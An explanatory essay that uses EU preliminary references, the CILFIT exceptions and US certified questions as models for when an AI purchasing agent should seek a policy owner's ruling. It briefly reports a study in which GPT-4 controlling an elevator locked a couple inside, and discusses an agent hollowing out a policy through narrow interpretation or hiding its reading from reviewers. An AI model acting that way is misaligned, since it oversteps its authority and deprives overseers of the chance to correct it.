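# When an AI agent should ask a policy's owner for a ruling: preliminary references, acte clair and certified questions as models

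## What it means to refer a question of interpretation

In law, a referral is a request from one decision-maker to another for a ruling on what a rule means. The body handling the case pauses it, puts the question to whoever has authority over the rule, and then uses the answer to decide the case. Courts do this when they have to apply law that another court has final authority to interpret. AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks such as ordering goods or answering customers with little supervision) face a similar choice when they work under an organization's written policies. Eventually a case comes up that the wording does not plainly cover, and the agent can either interpret the policy itself or ask the policy owner, the person or office with authority to say what the policy means.

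Suppose a company's purchasing agent must follow a rule, owned by the head of procurement, that "purchases above $5,000 need two quotes." An employee asks the agent to buy a one-year software subscription at $450 a month. Each payment is far below the limit, but the total for the year is $5,400. The agent needs a second quote if the subscription counts as one purchase, but can place the order now if each month counts as a separate purchase.

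### Facts, wishes and meaning

This order calls for a referral only if the agent has the contract and knows what the employee wants, but still can't tell whether "purchase" in the rule means a payment or a commitment. Only the head of procurement can settle that question. If the agent doesn't know whether the contract commits the company for twelve months or lets it cancel after any month, it can check the vendor's terms. If it doesn't know whether the employee wants a full year or only the four months that a project will last, it can ask the employee.

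It makes sense to establish the facts and what the employee wants before asking what the rule means, because the answers can make that question unnecessary. For example, four months at $450 come to $1,800, and no reading of the rule requires a second quote for that amount. It is also a mistake to ask the employee what the rule means just because they are already in the conversation and will probably reply within minutes. The employee has no authority over the rule and usually wants the order to go through.

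### Interpretation and application

Interpretation settles what a rule means in general, while application decides whether particular facts fall under that meaning. Suppose the head of procurement rules that a subscription counts as one purchase, at the total price the company has committed to pay. This ruling is an interpretation, and it holds for every subscription the company buys. The agent applies it when it reads the vendor's contract, finds a twelve-month commitment, calculates a total of $5,400 and looks for a second quote. The head of procurement doesn't need to see the contract.

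EU law divides the work between courts along the same line. According to the Court of Justice's *Recommendations to national courts and tribunals*, the Court takes the facts of a dispute into account but "does not itself apply EU law to that dispute". The court that asked must draw the conclusions for the case.

In practice national courts often ask for more. Bobek (2021), in *Opinion of Advocate General Bobek delivered on 15 April 2021*, gave several examples. (An Advocate General gives the Court of Justice a public, non-binding opinion before the judges rule.) One concerns the rule that airlines owe compensation for cancelled flights unless "extraordinary circumstances" excuse them. The Court defined these early on as events that are not inherent in the airline's normal activity and are beyond its actual control. National courts then asked whether the definition covers a collision with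 a bird, the closure of airspace after a volcanic eruption, an unruly passenger, and a tyre damaged by debris on the runway. Bobek doubted that these were questions of interpretation, because the Court had already given the general rule and each new incident was only a set of facts to apply it to. The purchasing agent would be doing the same thing if, after the ruling on subscriptions, it went back to the head of procurement about a twelve-month phone contract and again about a twelve-month licence for design software.

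The line between interpreting a rule and applying it is not sharp. The wool importers whose lawsuit produced the leading EU case on the duty to refer argued that doubts about applying a rule are above all doubts about its interpretation. Legal writers on statutes have made much the same point, and Bobek called a clear border between the two a unicorn. For example, if the company can cancel a one-year subscription after three months for a fee, it is unclear whether it has committed to three months' payments, to those payments plus the fee, or to the full year. The agent has a ruling that refers to commitment, but it would have to extend that ruling to cover this case.

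Bobek offered two aids for telling interpretation from application. The first is that application becomes interpretation when the referring court wants the existing definition narrowed, widened, qualified or abandoned. The second is that a judge in doubt can consider whether the question is likely to come up again, before the same court or others. The second seems more useful for an agent because it does not require a theory of where interpretation ends. A ruling on early-cancellation clauses, which are common in software contracts, would settle many later orders, whereas a clause that one vendor wrote for one customer may never come up again.

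### The preliminary reference

The EU procedure rests on *Article 267* of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), which gives the Court of Justice jurisdiction to give preliminary rulings on what the treaties mean, and on the meaning and validity of what the EU's institutions enact. When such a question comes up, any national court "may" ask for a ruling "if it considers that a decision on the question is necessary" for its judgment. But if the case is before a court of last instance, meaning one "against whose decisions there is no judicial remedy under national law", that court "shall bring the matter before the Court".

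The verb is stricter for the last court because nobody in the national system can correct its misreadings of EU law, and the courts below tend to follow them. A higher court can correct a lower court's misreading on appeal. Bobek traced the duty to the 1977 judgment *Hoffmann-La Roche*, where the Court of Justice said the duty was meant to prevent a body of national case-law that conflicts with EU law from taking hold in any member state.

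National judges make the reference. The parties may press for one but cannot compel it, and a court can refer on its own initiative. The court pauses the case and sends its question to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg. Since October 2024, the Court of Justice has still received every request but passes those that fall wholly within six technical fields, including value added tax and air passengers' compensation, to the General Court, the EU's other court in Luxembourg (Court of Justice, 2024). The national court then decides the case in accordance with the answer.

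For the comparison with agents, the answer's effect beyond that one case matters more. Lenaerts (2026), the Court's president, explains in his lecture *A Constructive Dialogue* that a ruling has authority in every other pending case, in any member state, to which the same provision applies, so one question from a court in Craiova can settle a point for judges in Lisbon and Helsinki. References are also fairly rare. By Lenaerts's figures, Romanian courts made 397 between 2007 and 2025, about 21 a year, which is the third-highest total among the countries that have joined the EU since 2004.

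Read literally, "shall" would send every question of EU law that reaches a last-instance court to Luxembourg. The Court set limits in the Court of Justice's *C.I.L.F.I.T. v Ministry of Health* (1982), usually written CILFIT. Italian textile firms were contesting a health inspection levy of 700 lire per quintal on imported wool, and relied on a European regulation that barred such charges on certain animal products. The ministry replied that wool so obviously fell outside the regulation that there was nothing to ask. Italy's Court of Cassation, a court of last instance, asked the Court of Justice whether the treaty left room for that kind of reply. The Court held that it did, and named three exceptions to the duty:

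- The question is irrelevant, because no answer to it could affect the outcome of the case.
- The Court has already interpreted the point, an exception that goes by the French name *acte éclairé*.
- The correct reading is so obvious that it leaves no scope for reasonable doubt, which lawyers call *acte clair*.

The Court explained the treaty article and left the Italian judges to decide on the wool levy. In the Court of Justice's *Case C-767/23 [Remling]* (2026), the judges repeated that a court of last instance must refer questions of interpretation unless one of the three exceptions applies.

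### The certified question

American federal courts need a similar device for a different reason. They hear many disputes that federal law does not govern, and typically have jurisdiction because the parties come from different states. In *Erie Railroad Co. v. Tompkins* (1938), the US Supreme Court held that in such cases the federal court must apply state law, including the law declared in the decisions of the state's highest court. A federal judge in Chicago may therefore have to apply Wisconsin law as the Wisconsin Supreme Court understands it, although the judge's decisions cannot be appealed to that court.

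When the state's highest court has not yet ruled on a question, the federal judge has to predict what it would decide. Lawyers call this prediction an Erie guess. These guesses are sometimes wrong, and Ripple and Gallagher (2020), in *Certification Comes of Age*, cite an example from the federal appeals court on which Ripple sits. In 1993 that court predicted that the Wisconsin Supreme Court would not follow a lower state court's broad reading of the doctrine of informed consent, but in 1995 the Wisconsin Supreme Court adopted that reading.

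Certification lets a federal court ask a state's highest court about state law instead of guessing. Florida's legislature passed an early statute letting federal courts send doubtful points of Florida law to the state's supreme court. The US Supreme Court pointed to that statute in *Clay v. Sun Insurance Office* (1960), where a federal appeals court had indicated that it could not confidently guess how the Florida judges would read another Florida law. The Court gave fuller guidance in *Lehman Brothers v. Schein* (1974). Federal appeals judges in New York had decided a point of Florida company law because they thought Florida's court would "probably" follow a New York decision. The Supreme Court set their judgment aside and told them to reconsider whether to certify, observing that judges in New York who predict uncertain Florida law do so as "outsiders". The Court also said that doubt about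 state law does not oblige a federal court to certify, even where the procedure is available. Certification is therefore discretionary, like a reference under the "may" in Article 267, and American law has no equivalent of that article's "shall".

A federal court, at a party's request or on its own initiative, can certify a question of state law to the state's highest court if the state's rules allow it. Those rules generally require that the answer will, or at least may, determine the case, and that no controlling state precedent exists. The federal court may pause its case while it waits. The state court decides whether to accept the question. Some questions go unanswered, and answers can take months. If the state court answers, the federal court applies the answer to the facts and gives judgment. By 2020 every state except North Carolina allowed certification. The counts in Ripple and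 Gallagher's database search add up to 228 certified questions from the federal appeals courts in roughly five years, 84 of them from the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states.

### How far the comparison reaches

Neither procedure says anything about AI agents. Applying them to a purchasing agent is an analogy, and it needs some defence.

Part of the case for looking to law comes from He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025). In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, they argue that AI systems under written principles face ambiguity familiar to courts, both in how people draft the rules and in how the systems apply them. They also argue that the usual methods of training models to follow principles lack safeguards comparable to those of a legal system. In one of their examples, GPT-4, now an old model, controlled an elevator under Isaac Asimov's fictional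 laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm. When told of a lockdown during an epidemic, it acted on one reading of "harm" and shut a couple inside for their own safety. He and colleagues test two remedies, clearer rules and explicit instructions on how to interpret them. Neither involves stopping to ask someone, so their work doesn't show that referral in particular would help.

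Referral makes sense in an organization only if the setting resembles that of the courts in three respects. First, there must be an authority, such as the head of procurement, who is distinct from whoever applies the rule. If the rule's author has left and nobody has taken responsibility for it, the agent can collect opinions about the rule but cannot get a ruling.

Referral also depends on many people or agents applying the same rule, because much of a ruling's value lies in later cases. Human buyers and other software agents at the company will also handle subscriptions, and if they read "purchase" differently, the same order will need two quotes in one department and one in another. Even a single AI agent may be inconsistent in this way. A model can unpredictably read "harm" narrowly in one case and broadly in another, as He and colleagues point out.

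Asking must also impose a burden. If it didn't, the agent could refer every doubt and would need no exceptions. Bobek warned that if last-instance courts applied CILFIT literally, the Court of Justice's annual caseload would grow by several orders of magnitude and the system would soon collapse. A question to the head of procurement takes minutes, while one to a court takes months, but an agent that handles hundreds of orders a day could still fill that person's week with questions.

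An agent's question to a policy's owner still differs from a preliminary reference in two ways. First, the Court of Justice interprets regulations that other institutions wrote, whereas the head of procurement can rewrite the two-quote rule, so an answer may change the policy as well as interpret it. Second, Lenaerts describes the preliminary reference as a dialogue between equals, in which the national court alone judges whether it needs to ask, subject to the Court of Justice's control of admissibility. An agent lacks that independence, because the head of procurement can instruct it to ask about every subscription or never to ask about one again.

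## Deciding whether the agent may ask or must ask

The purchasing agent has the facts and the employee's request, which is for a twelve-month subscription at $450 a month. It still can't tell whether "purchase" means each monthly payment or the full year's commitment. Before anyone considers how doubtful the rule is, the organization has to decide whether the agent may or must ask the head of procurement. EU law requires some courts to ask, while American law leaves the choice to the judge.

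### The duty on the last court

Bobek says the lower courts' "may" and the last court's "shall" in Article 267 serve different purposes. The option to refer helps a judge decide the case at hand, although the answers also accumulate as precedents over the years. The duty to refer protects the legal system as a whole by preventing national case-law that conflicts with EU law from becoming established. Bobek also cites the justification that the last court is an individual's final chance to assert a right under EU law.

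Even a court whose decision nobody can appeal does not always have to refer. In *Hoffmann-La Roche AG v Centrafarm* (1977), the higher regional court in Karlsruhe was hearing an application for an interim injunction, a provisional order that holds until a full trial. The Court of Justice held that a court hearing such an application has no duty to refer, even if its order is final, provided that each party can start or demand full proceedings in which a court can re-examine the question and refer it. The Karlsruhe judges could still refer at once, since urgency does not rule out a reference. The duty therefore arises when a reading can no longer be corrected, and a court's rank is only a rough guide to that.

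### The American choice

In *Lehman Brothers v. Schein*, the Supreme Court left certification to the "sound discretion" of federal courts, and Justice Douglas, writing for a unanimous Court, explained what favours it. Shareholders alleged that the president of Lum's, a Florida company, had passed on disappointing profit forecasts before the public heard of them, and that investment funds had then sold shares before the price fell. The Florida Supreme Court had never considered whether people who profit from such a tip owe the gains to the company. Douglas thought certification "particularly appropriate" because the question was new, Florida law was very unsettled, and the judges were far away in New York. He added that in the long run certification saves time and resources and helps federal and state courts cooperate.

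Justice Rehnquist agreed, but wrote separately to stress how wide the discretion is. He accepted that certification is more likely to produce the correct reading of state law, but it also takes more time and money than a federal court's own ruling. Florida's rules gave the parties up to 60 days to file new written arguments and normally split the costs between them. Rehnquist would not disturb a federal court's ruling merely because it could have certified, provided the court believes it can resolve the point with the research materials at hand and makes the effort. He was also unimpressed that the defendants had first asked for certification after more than two years of litigation, when they had already lost on appeal.

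Two later cases add a reason largely unrelated to saving effort. In *Arizonans for Official English v. Arizona* (1997), lower federal courts had struck down an amendment to Arizona's constitution that made English the state's official language, without first asking the Arizona Supreme Court what it meant. The US Supreme Court criticized them for this and held that a novel, unsettled question of state law is enough to justify certification, without special circumstances. The Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Certification to State Supreme Courts in the Sixth Circuit* cites the judgment as a continued endorsement of certification, in the same words about time, energy and resources that Douglas had used.

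In *McKesson v. Doe* (2020), a police officer injured at a protest in Louisiana sued the man who had organized it. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, held that Louisiana law allowed the claim, which raised the question whether the claim violated the organizer's First Amendment right to free speech. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to answer that question. The justices presumed that federal courts are competent to apply state law, and described certification before a constitutional ruling as advisable in "exceptional instances". They considered this case exceptional, partly because it raised new issues that called for the state courts' judgment. They also reasoned, in a passage that 600 Camp's *When to Certify (from SCOTUS)* quotes, that certification would ensure that any conflict with the First Amendment was not "purely hypothetical", since no constitutional question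 would remain if Louisiana law did not allow the suit.

The same reasoning applies when a company's policy seems to conflict with a higher-ranking obligation. Suppose the company has an exclusive contract with one software vendor, and collecting a rival quote might breach it. If "purchase" in the policy means a single payment, the subscription needs no second quote and there is no conflict. The agent would do better to ask the head of procurement what "purchase" means before asking the legal department about the contract.

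*Certification to the State Supreme Courts in the Tenth Circuit* (Hart and Neureiter, 2026) describes how the federal appeals court for Colorado, Utah and four neighbouring states has come to use this discretion. Its judges tend to certify when the answer may decide the case and the question is new enough that they feel "uncomfortable" deciding it without guidance. They decide for themselves when they see "a reasonably clear and principled course". In one case, victims of a shooting sued a handgun manufacturer under New Mexico law and wanted the state's supreme court to say whether it recognized such a claim. The federal judges refused to certify the question because courts elsewhere showed a clear trend against such claims. In another case, they certified the question of whether a petrol seller in New Mexico must refuse to serve a visibly drunk driver, because they had almost no authority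 from any state and the answer would affect New Mexico's policy on drunk driving.

### What discretion produces

Courts with the same discretion certify very different numbers of questions. Of the 228 that Ripple and Gallagher counted over about five years, 84 came from the Ninth Circuit. The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, certified seven, and the Sixth, which covers Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee, certified six.

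These counts are an imperfect measure of judges' willingness to certify, because they don't adjust for how many doubtful questions of state law each court heard and they leave out cases in which a judge considered certifying and then made an Erie guess. The breadth of a state's rules on who may send questions doesn't seem to explain much. Hart and Neureiter found that the highest courts of the six Tenth Circuit states each accepted between two (Kansas) and seventeen (Utah) certified cases from 2015 to 2025, and that broader rules had not led to significantly more.

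The Ninth Circuit certified far fewer questions in 1990–94, with a total of 23. The number rose partly because California, the circuit's largest state, adopted certification only after 1995. The count fell in other circuits, from 49 to 26 in the Eleventh, which includes Florida, from 11 to 2 in the Eighth, and from 15 to 1 in the District of Columbia Circuit.

How often a court has been wrong affects how readily it certifies questions. Douglas noted that the Fifth Circuit's willingness to certify came in part from "frequent state court repudiation" of its readings of state law. An agent that guesses badly will keep guessing unless someone tells it, or whoever configures it, when the head of procurement rejects one of its readings.

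A federal court can certify a question without waiting for a party to ask, and an agent needs to be able to do the same. In *Lehman Brothers* the defendants at least had a reason to want a ruling from Florida, though they asked late. The purchasing agent usually has only the employee, who wants the order to go through and has no reason to suggest a delay. If the agent waits for someone to request a ruling, it will seldom seek one, so an organization that requires the agent to ask cannot make that duty depend on a request.

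### Reading a policy and setting it aside

EU law has a stricter rule for doubts about whether an EU act is valid. In *Foto-Frost v Hauptzollamt Lübeck-Ost* (1987), a West German dealer had bought East German binoculars through Denmark and the United Kingdom. Customs officers let them in duty-free but later decided that duty was payable. The local customs office was willing to waive the duty, but the amount was above the limit for a local decision, and the European Commission refused. The finance court in Hamburg thought the conditions for a waiver were met, and asked the Court of Justice whether a national court could declare the Commission's decision invalid.

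The Court of Justice held that no national court, at any level, may declare an EU act invalid. A national court may examine a challenge to an act, reject it and continue to apply the act, because that leaves the act standing. If national courts disagreed about validity, the same act would be law in one country and not in another. The treaty also gave the Court of Justice sole power to annul EU acts when someone challenges them directly, and it would be incoherent to let every national court do the equivalent. The judges added that the institution that made the act can take part in proceedings in Luxembourg and defend it there. They then examined the Commission's decision and found it invalid, so the Hamburg judges had been right about the decision but were still required to refer the question.

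Serious arguments supported the opposite result. The treaty says that lower courts "may" refer questions of validity, as it does for interpretation. Advocate General Mancini, who advised the Court in *Foto-Frost*, counted at least ten national decisions that pointed the other way, seven of them without reservation. Their defenders argued that a lower court's finding of invalidity affects only the case before it, that the losing side can appeal, and that the Court of Justice would avoid a flood of references. Mancini still recommended a ban on such findings, with an exception for some urgent interim proceedings, and the Court left room for a qualification of that kind. *Opinion of Mr Advocate General Ruiz-Jarabo Colomer delivered on 30 June 2005*, from another case, calls the obligation to refer "purely a product of case-law" and considers whether it might have exceptions. The CILFIT exceptions,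 at least, do not apply to it, as Bobek explains, so a national court that finds an EU act obviously invalid must still refer the question.

An agent could follow almost the same rule. It may interpret the two-quote policy. It may also reject an employee's argument that the policy lapsed when the company reorganized, and keep collecting quotes. But if it finds the argument convincing, it should take it to the head of procurement, who owns the policy and should decide whether it still applies. The reasons for the rule apply here too. If one agent treats the policy as lapsed while another follows it, the policy will apply in one department but not in another. The head of procurement may also know of a reason to keep the policy that the text doesn't mention, such as a promise to the auditors.

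One weakness of the rule is that an agent can get round it through interpretation. If the agent read "purchase" to exclude anything bought online, the policy would no longer apply to most orders, even though the agent claimed only to be explaining a word. A reading that leaves a policy applying to almost nothing should therefore count as a challenge to the policy and go to the owner.

The other difficulty arises when following a policy looks unlawful or harmful. *Foto-Frost* does not require anyone to apply a doubtful rule while waiting for a ruling. The Hamburg court had provisionally suspended the demand for duty before it sent its questions to the Court of Justice. An agent can likewise hold an order without declaring the policy behind it void.

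### When an agent is in the position of the last court

Most doubts will be about what a policy means. For doubts of this kind, a European court's duty to ask for a ruling depends on whether anyone can still correct its reading. An agent has no fixed place in a hierarchy of courts, so whether it resembles a court of last instance depends on what it is about to do.

The clearest case for requiring an agent to ask is an action that nobody can reverse. If the vendor allows free cancellation within 30 days, someone at the company has a month to notice that the subscription needed a second quote and cancel it. If the company pays a year's fee in advance with no refund, it can't recover the money. The same problem arises when an agent deletes files because it thinks a records policy means the company no longer needs them. *Hoffmann-La Roche* supports this distinction, since the court making the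 interim order had no duty to refer the question only because full proceedings could reopen it.

An agent also has the last word when nobody will review its reading, even if the action is easy to undo. The company's review procedure can catch a misreading only if the reviewer sees the reading as well as the result. If the agent records the order as "$450, below limit", a finance officer who checks that $450 is below $5,000 will approve it without learning that the agent had to choose between two meanings of "purchase". Somebody also needs a reason to object. In court, the party who loses under a provisional ruling can insist on a full hearing. In the purchasing case, the employee is content, and the vendor who might have offered a lower price never hears about the order.

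Repetition matters even when each action is small and reversible. If forty copies of the agent all read "purchase" as a single payment, subscriptions throughout the company will go through without a second quote, and after a year staff may take this for the policy. This is the closest equivalent to the body of wrong case-law that the European duty exists to prevent. Lower courts follow a supreme court because of its authority, and a lower judge who disagrees can say so. The problem is worse with copies of a model, which tend to agree because they share the same training and instructions, so their agreement is very weak evidence that the reading is right. Copies can also disagree, since a model may read the same word differently from one case to the next, as He and colleagues pointed out. The company then gets conflicting readings, which the duty is also meant to prevent.

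In a court of last instance these conditions usually occur together. An agent often meets some without the others, and they do not seem equally weighty. An irreversible order for $30 of printer paper that nobody will check hardly justifies requiring the agent to interrupt the head of procurement. European law makes no exception for small sums, but by the time a dispute reaches a last-instance court, the parties have already spent a good deal on it, so the extra cost of a reference is easier to accept. Repetition is the condition that best justifies a duty on its own, because one answer then settles many orders. A sensible rule would require the agent to ask when its reading will govern many later cases, or when it is about to take a serious step that nobody can undo or nobody will examine. It could leave the remaining cases to the agent's judgment.

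### The case for discretion

Much can be said for leaving the whole decision to judgment, as American law does. People tend to ignore a duty that is too broad. Bobek thought that the European system works "because no one in fact applies CILFIT, certainly not to its letter". If he is right, last-instance courts already exercise something like the American discretion, without admitting it. A judge knows which references would be pointless and finds a way not to make them, but an agent that takes an absolute duty literally could send the head of procurement every question that has a trace of doubt in it.

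Rehnquist's point about cost also applies to agents. Whoever handles the case knows what materials are available and how long the parties have waited. The Tenth Circuit has said that it will not "trouble our sister state courts" over every arguably unsettled question, and an agent should likewise not refer every such question to a company's procurement office.

American judges may choose whether to ask because the system presumes they are competent to read state law. Nobody should presume the same of an agent before testing it. Deciding whether to ask also takes the same ability as reading the policy, so an agent that has missed an ambiguity will see no reason to refer it. If the duty to ask depends on visible features of the action, such as a payment with no refund or the deletion of records, the agent at least knows when to check its reading again. The organization can list those actions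 in advance. With such a list, the duty also doesn't depend on whether anyone will review the agent's work, which the agent may have to guess, while a court can learn from the rules of procedure whether anyone can appeal its decision.

The Tenth Circuit generally refuses to certify a question when a party asks only after losing, a practice that suits AI agents badly. In one case that Hart and Neureiter describe, the request came after two district court decisions and three appellate ones, and the judges thought that certifying so late would waste the effort already spent. An agent interprets a policy in seconds, so little work is wasted if it refers the question after an employee disputes its reading. The employee's objection may even be the first sign that the policy has a second meaning. The agent should ask before it acts, while an answer can still change the outcome.

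### What developers tell their models

Two leading developers have published general guidance for their models, and both largely let the model decide whether to ask. When a model is unsure what a user wants, the 2025 editions of OpenAI's *Model Spec* allow it to ask a question, give an answer that fits several readings of the request, or proceed on a plausible assumption while stating it and inviting correction. The choice depends on how likely the assumption is to be right, how serious a mistake would be and how much a question would burden the user. The *Model Spec* notes that a wrong assumption can cause real harm when the model acts as an agent.

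Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models asks the model to seek clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous. But if instructions from an operator, the business that deploys the model, are ambiguous, Claude should look for the best overall interpretation, and should generally raise the problem with the user only if the operator seems to have meant the user to see the instructions. On long tasks, Claude should try to avoid delays, for instance by asking a question and continuing with other work while it waits. The constitution says a pause is most likely to be worthwhile just before a potentially destructive action. It also warns that copies of a model share the same weights, the numbers fixed by training, so consistent mistakes compound. This is the problem of repetition again, but the constitution does not derive a duty to ask from it.

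This guidance covers irreversible actions better than policy questions. It is written mainly with the user and the operator in mind. In the purchasing example, the employee is the user, the two-quote rule is probably in the operator's instructions, and the head of procurement may not be part of the conversation. An agent following either document could reasonably choose the more likely meaning of "purchase" and place the order. A company that wants a ruling first has to require one in its instructions, name the policy's owner, and give the agent a way to reach that person.

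## Ruling out questions that do not matter or are already answered

An agent can check two of the three CILFIT exceptions before it considers how clear a rule is. One covers questions whose answer would not affect the case, and the other covers points the authority has already ruled on. Neither check requires the agent to judge which reading of the rule is right.

### Comparing the action under each reading

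In CILFIT, the Court of Justice held that a last-instance court is as free as any other court to decide whether it needs an answer on EU law to give judgment. Bobek thought it debatable whether irrelevance is an exception to the duty to refer, since the Court of Justice would reject an irrelevant question as inadmissible. On that reasoning, a national court has neither a duty nor permission to refer an irrelevant question.

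To apply the test, an agent lists the plausible readings of the rule, works out what it would do under each, and asks the owner only if the actions differ. The table shows this test applied to the $450-a-month subscription and some variations.

| Situation | "Purchase" means each payment | "Purchase" means the year's commitment | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quote on file | Place the order | Get a second quote | Yes |
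| Two quotes on file | Place the order | Place the order | No |
| One quote on file, price is $5,200 a month | Get a second quote | Get a second quote | No |
| Department has no budget left | Decline the order | Decline the order | No |

European courts face cases like the one in the last row. According to the Court of Justice's *The Court clarifies its case-law in Cilfit* (2021), a last-instance court may decline to refer a question if its own procedural rules make the argument that raises the question inadmissible, because the court then doesn't need the answer.

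The answer to one question can also make another irrelevant. In the dispute Bobek was advising on, two contractors that cleaned Italian railway premises wanted a higher price because their staff costs had risen. Italy's Council of State asked whether EU law, including a procurement directive, allowed national rules that excluded such a price review. It also asked whether the directive was valid if the directive itself excluded price reviews. The Court of Justice replied in 2018 that the directive permitted the national rules, and treated the question about validity as hypothetical.

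The comparison depends on which readings the agent lists. An agent with two quotes on file may overlook that the rule might require recent quotes, or quotes for the same contract length. It should check the quotes against the strictest reading it can reasonably defend. "Action" also has to include everything the agent does about the order. If one reading would send the order to a finance officer for approval and the other would not, the actions differ even though the company buys the software either way.

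Sometimes the agent can make the question irrelevant by collecting a second quote, which satisfies both readings. If a rival vendor publishes its prices, this may take less time than messaging the head of procurement. This works for a single order, but it is a poor way to handle a doubt that comes up every week. The company would end up following the stricter reading for every subscription without anyone having chosen it, and the head of procurement would never learn that the wording is unclear.

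CILFIT ties relevance to the case before the court, so a judge cannot refer a question merely because it will matter in a later case. A company can be more flexible and let an agent that keeps having the same doubt report it to the head of procurement, even when two quotes are on file, as long as this doesn't delay the order.

The American requirement that the answer will, or may, determine the case is narrower than CILFIT's test, because an answer can affect an outcome without determining it, for example by changing the amount one side owes. The choice between "will" and "may" affects when to ask. Under "will", the court must first deal with any other issue that could decide the case, just as the purchasing agent would check the department's budget and the vendor's security approval before asking about quotes. Under "may", the agent can ask while those checks are still running. The strict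 version seems better when the agent can finish the other checks in seconds, because it saves the head of procurement from ruling on orders that then fail for another reason. If a security review takes three weeks, asking at the start makes more sense.

### Rulings that already settle the point

The exception for points already decided goes back to the Court of Justice's *Da Costa en Schaake NV and Others/Nederlandse Belastingadministratie* (1963). Companies that had imported chemicals and bakelite junction boxes into the Netherlands from West Germany in 1960 objected to the customs duty, arguing that the treaty barred member states from raising duties on each other's goods. In September 1962, a Dutch tax court of last instance asked the Court of Justice whether companies could rely on that part of the treaty before national courts, and whether the change in duty was an unlawful increase.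 In February 1963, while these questions were pending, the Court answered identical ones in *Van Gend en Loos*. The European Commission argued that the Court should dismiss the *Da Costa* request because nothing was left to decide.

The Court of Justice refused to dismiss the Dutch court's question. It held that an earlier ruling may "deprive the obligation of its purpose" when a national court is obliged to refer a question, especially if the new question is materially identical. But a national court may always ask again, so the Court had to answer. Seven weeks after its first ruling, it repeated what it had decided, noted that nobody had presented a new factor, and referred the Dutch court to the earlier judgment.

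In 1982, the Court of Justice widened the exception in CILFIT, holding that the duty to refer can also cease to apply when the Court's earlier decisions have dealt with the same point of law, whatever kind of proceedings produced them and even if the questions are not strictly identical. In Bobek's view, a single judgment can be enough if it states the position clearly.

For the purchasing agent, this means that a ruling counts even if somebody else asked for it. If the head of procurement told a human buyer last year how to treat subscriptions, the agent can rely on that answer if it can find a record of it. If the head of procurement once approved a similar order without comment, the agent should not rely on that, because the approval may have had nothing to do with the meaning of "purchase". Another agent's reading is not a ruling either, however often that agent has followed it.

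How far a ruling extends depends on the point it settled. If the head of procurement has ruled that a subscription counts at its total committed price, a twelve-month phone contract raises materially the same question, as in *Da Costa*. A two-year photocopier lease isn't a subscription, but the doubt is again whether to count each payment or the whole commitment, and it would be odd to treat the lease differently. The agent can apply the ruling, as CILFIT allows. Cloud storage billed by use raises a new question, because the company commits to nothing in advance but expects to spend $9,000 over the year. Read literally, the ruling would put the price at zero, which the head of procurement may well not have intended.

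Under the Court of Justice's *Case C-767/23 [Remling]* (2026), a last-instance court can justify not referring an identical question simply by citing the earlier judgment, but it may need to give fuller reasons if the point is settled but the questions differ. An agent could likewise cite the ruling for the phone contract and add a sentence on the lease.

A court can also make the opposite mistake and read a ruling too narrowly. France's highest administrative court departed from a judgment about British legislation because the French scheme was different, and did not ask the Court of Justice whether the difference mattered. In 2018 the Court of Justice disagreed with the French court's reading of the law and held that France had breached EU law because its court had not referred the question. According to Bobek, such a finding had until then been possible only in theory. He did not challenge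 the outcome, but thought the Court had suddenly become much stricter than in its other recent judgments. An agent should therefore be as careful about exempting a case from a ruling as about extending the ruling to it. If it wants to exempt photocopier leases because a different team handles them, and nothing in the head of procurement's ruling suggests that the team matters, it should ask.

### Asking again and disagreeing

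A national court may still have questions after it receives a ruling. Bobek quotes the Court of Justice's settled position that a national court may refer again in the same case when it has difficulty understanding or applying the answer, when it has a fresh question of law, or when it has new considerations that might lead to a different answer. The Court's rules of procedure leave it to the national court to judge whether a ruling gives enough guidance.

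The Italian cleaning case concerned whether a last-instance court may stop after one reference. After the 2018 ruling, the contractors pressed the Council of State to send further questions. The Italian judges worried that successive requests would delay the case and invite abuse. The Court of Justice replied that a last-instance court that has already made one reference must make another if a question necessary to the outcome remains and none of the CILFIT exceptions applies.

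The purchasing agent could have similar reasons to ask again. If a subscription costs $4,900 before tax and $5,390 after it, the ruling on "total price" isn't clear enough to apply. If the agent discovers that many subscriptions have only one possible supplier, so no second quote is possible, the head of procurement may not have considered this and might want to revise the ruling. An employee's complaint that quotes take too long is a weaker reason, unless it contains information that the head of procurement lacked. The agent should also check whether the policy has changed since the ruling, because an answer about the old wording may not fit the new one.

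Sometimes two rulings conflict. Bobek thought a last-instance court must refer the question when it finds that the Court of Justice's own judgments diverge, since otherwise national courts would follow different judgments. An agent in a company often doesn't need to ask, because the head of procurement is free to change the policy and a later ruling on the same point normally replaces an earlier one. The agent needs to ask only if it can't tell whether the later ruling was meant to replace the earlier one.

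An agent that disagrees with a ruling has reason to ask about it, but should never depart from it on its own. Bobek writes that a last-instance court that wants to depart from the Court of Justice's interpretation must refer the question and explain its objection, and ideally propose a better reading. An agent that believes the ruling on subscriptions is mistaken can follow it or put the objection to the head of procurement. If the head of procurement considers the objection and keeps the ruling, other copies of the agent should not raise it again unless they have something new to add.

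### New facts under an old ruling

Bobek thought last-instance courts should apply the definition of "extraordinary circumstances" to each new flight incident themselves, by checking whether the event was not inherent in the airline's normal activity and was beyond its actual control. In his view, they had no duty to ask the Court of Justice about a deer or a naked man on the runway. Motor insurance had raised similar questions, such as whether "use of vehicles" covered a passenger who scraped the next car while opening a door, or a parked car that caught fire in a garage. Bobek accepted that the answers helped the courts that asked, but he agreed with an earlier Advocate General, Francis Jacobs, that detailed answers to very specific questions "may merely provoke further questions".

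He is more convincing about some of the four flight incidents than others. The volcanic ash is the easiest case. An airline neither causes an eruption nor controls the closure of airspace, so the event was extraordinary under the definition, and only the facts are new.

The bird strike is less clear because birds hit aircraft fairly often. It is inherent in an airline's activity if "inherent" covers any normal risk of flying, but not if the word covers only events that arise from how the airline runs and maintains its aircraft. The definition fits both meanings, and the choice between them affects many other events. For the damaged tyre, a court also has to know whether to look at the part that failed or at what damaged it. Replacing worn tyres is an ordinary part of running an airline, while debris on a runway may have nothing to do with the airline. A court with a well-reasoned answer on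 bird strikes could probably have worked out the tyre case itself.

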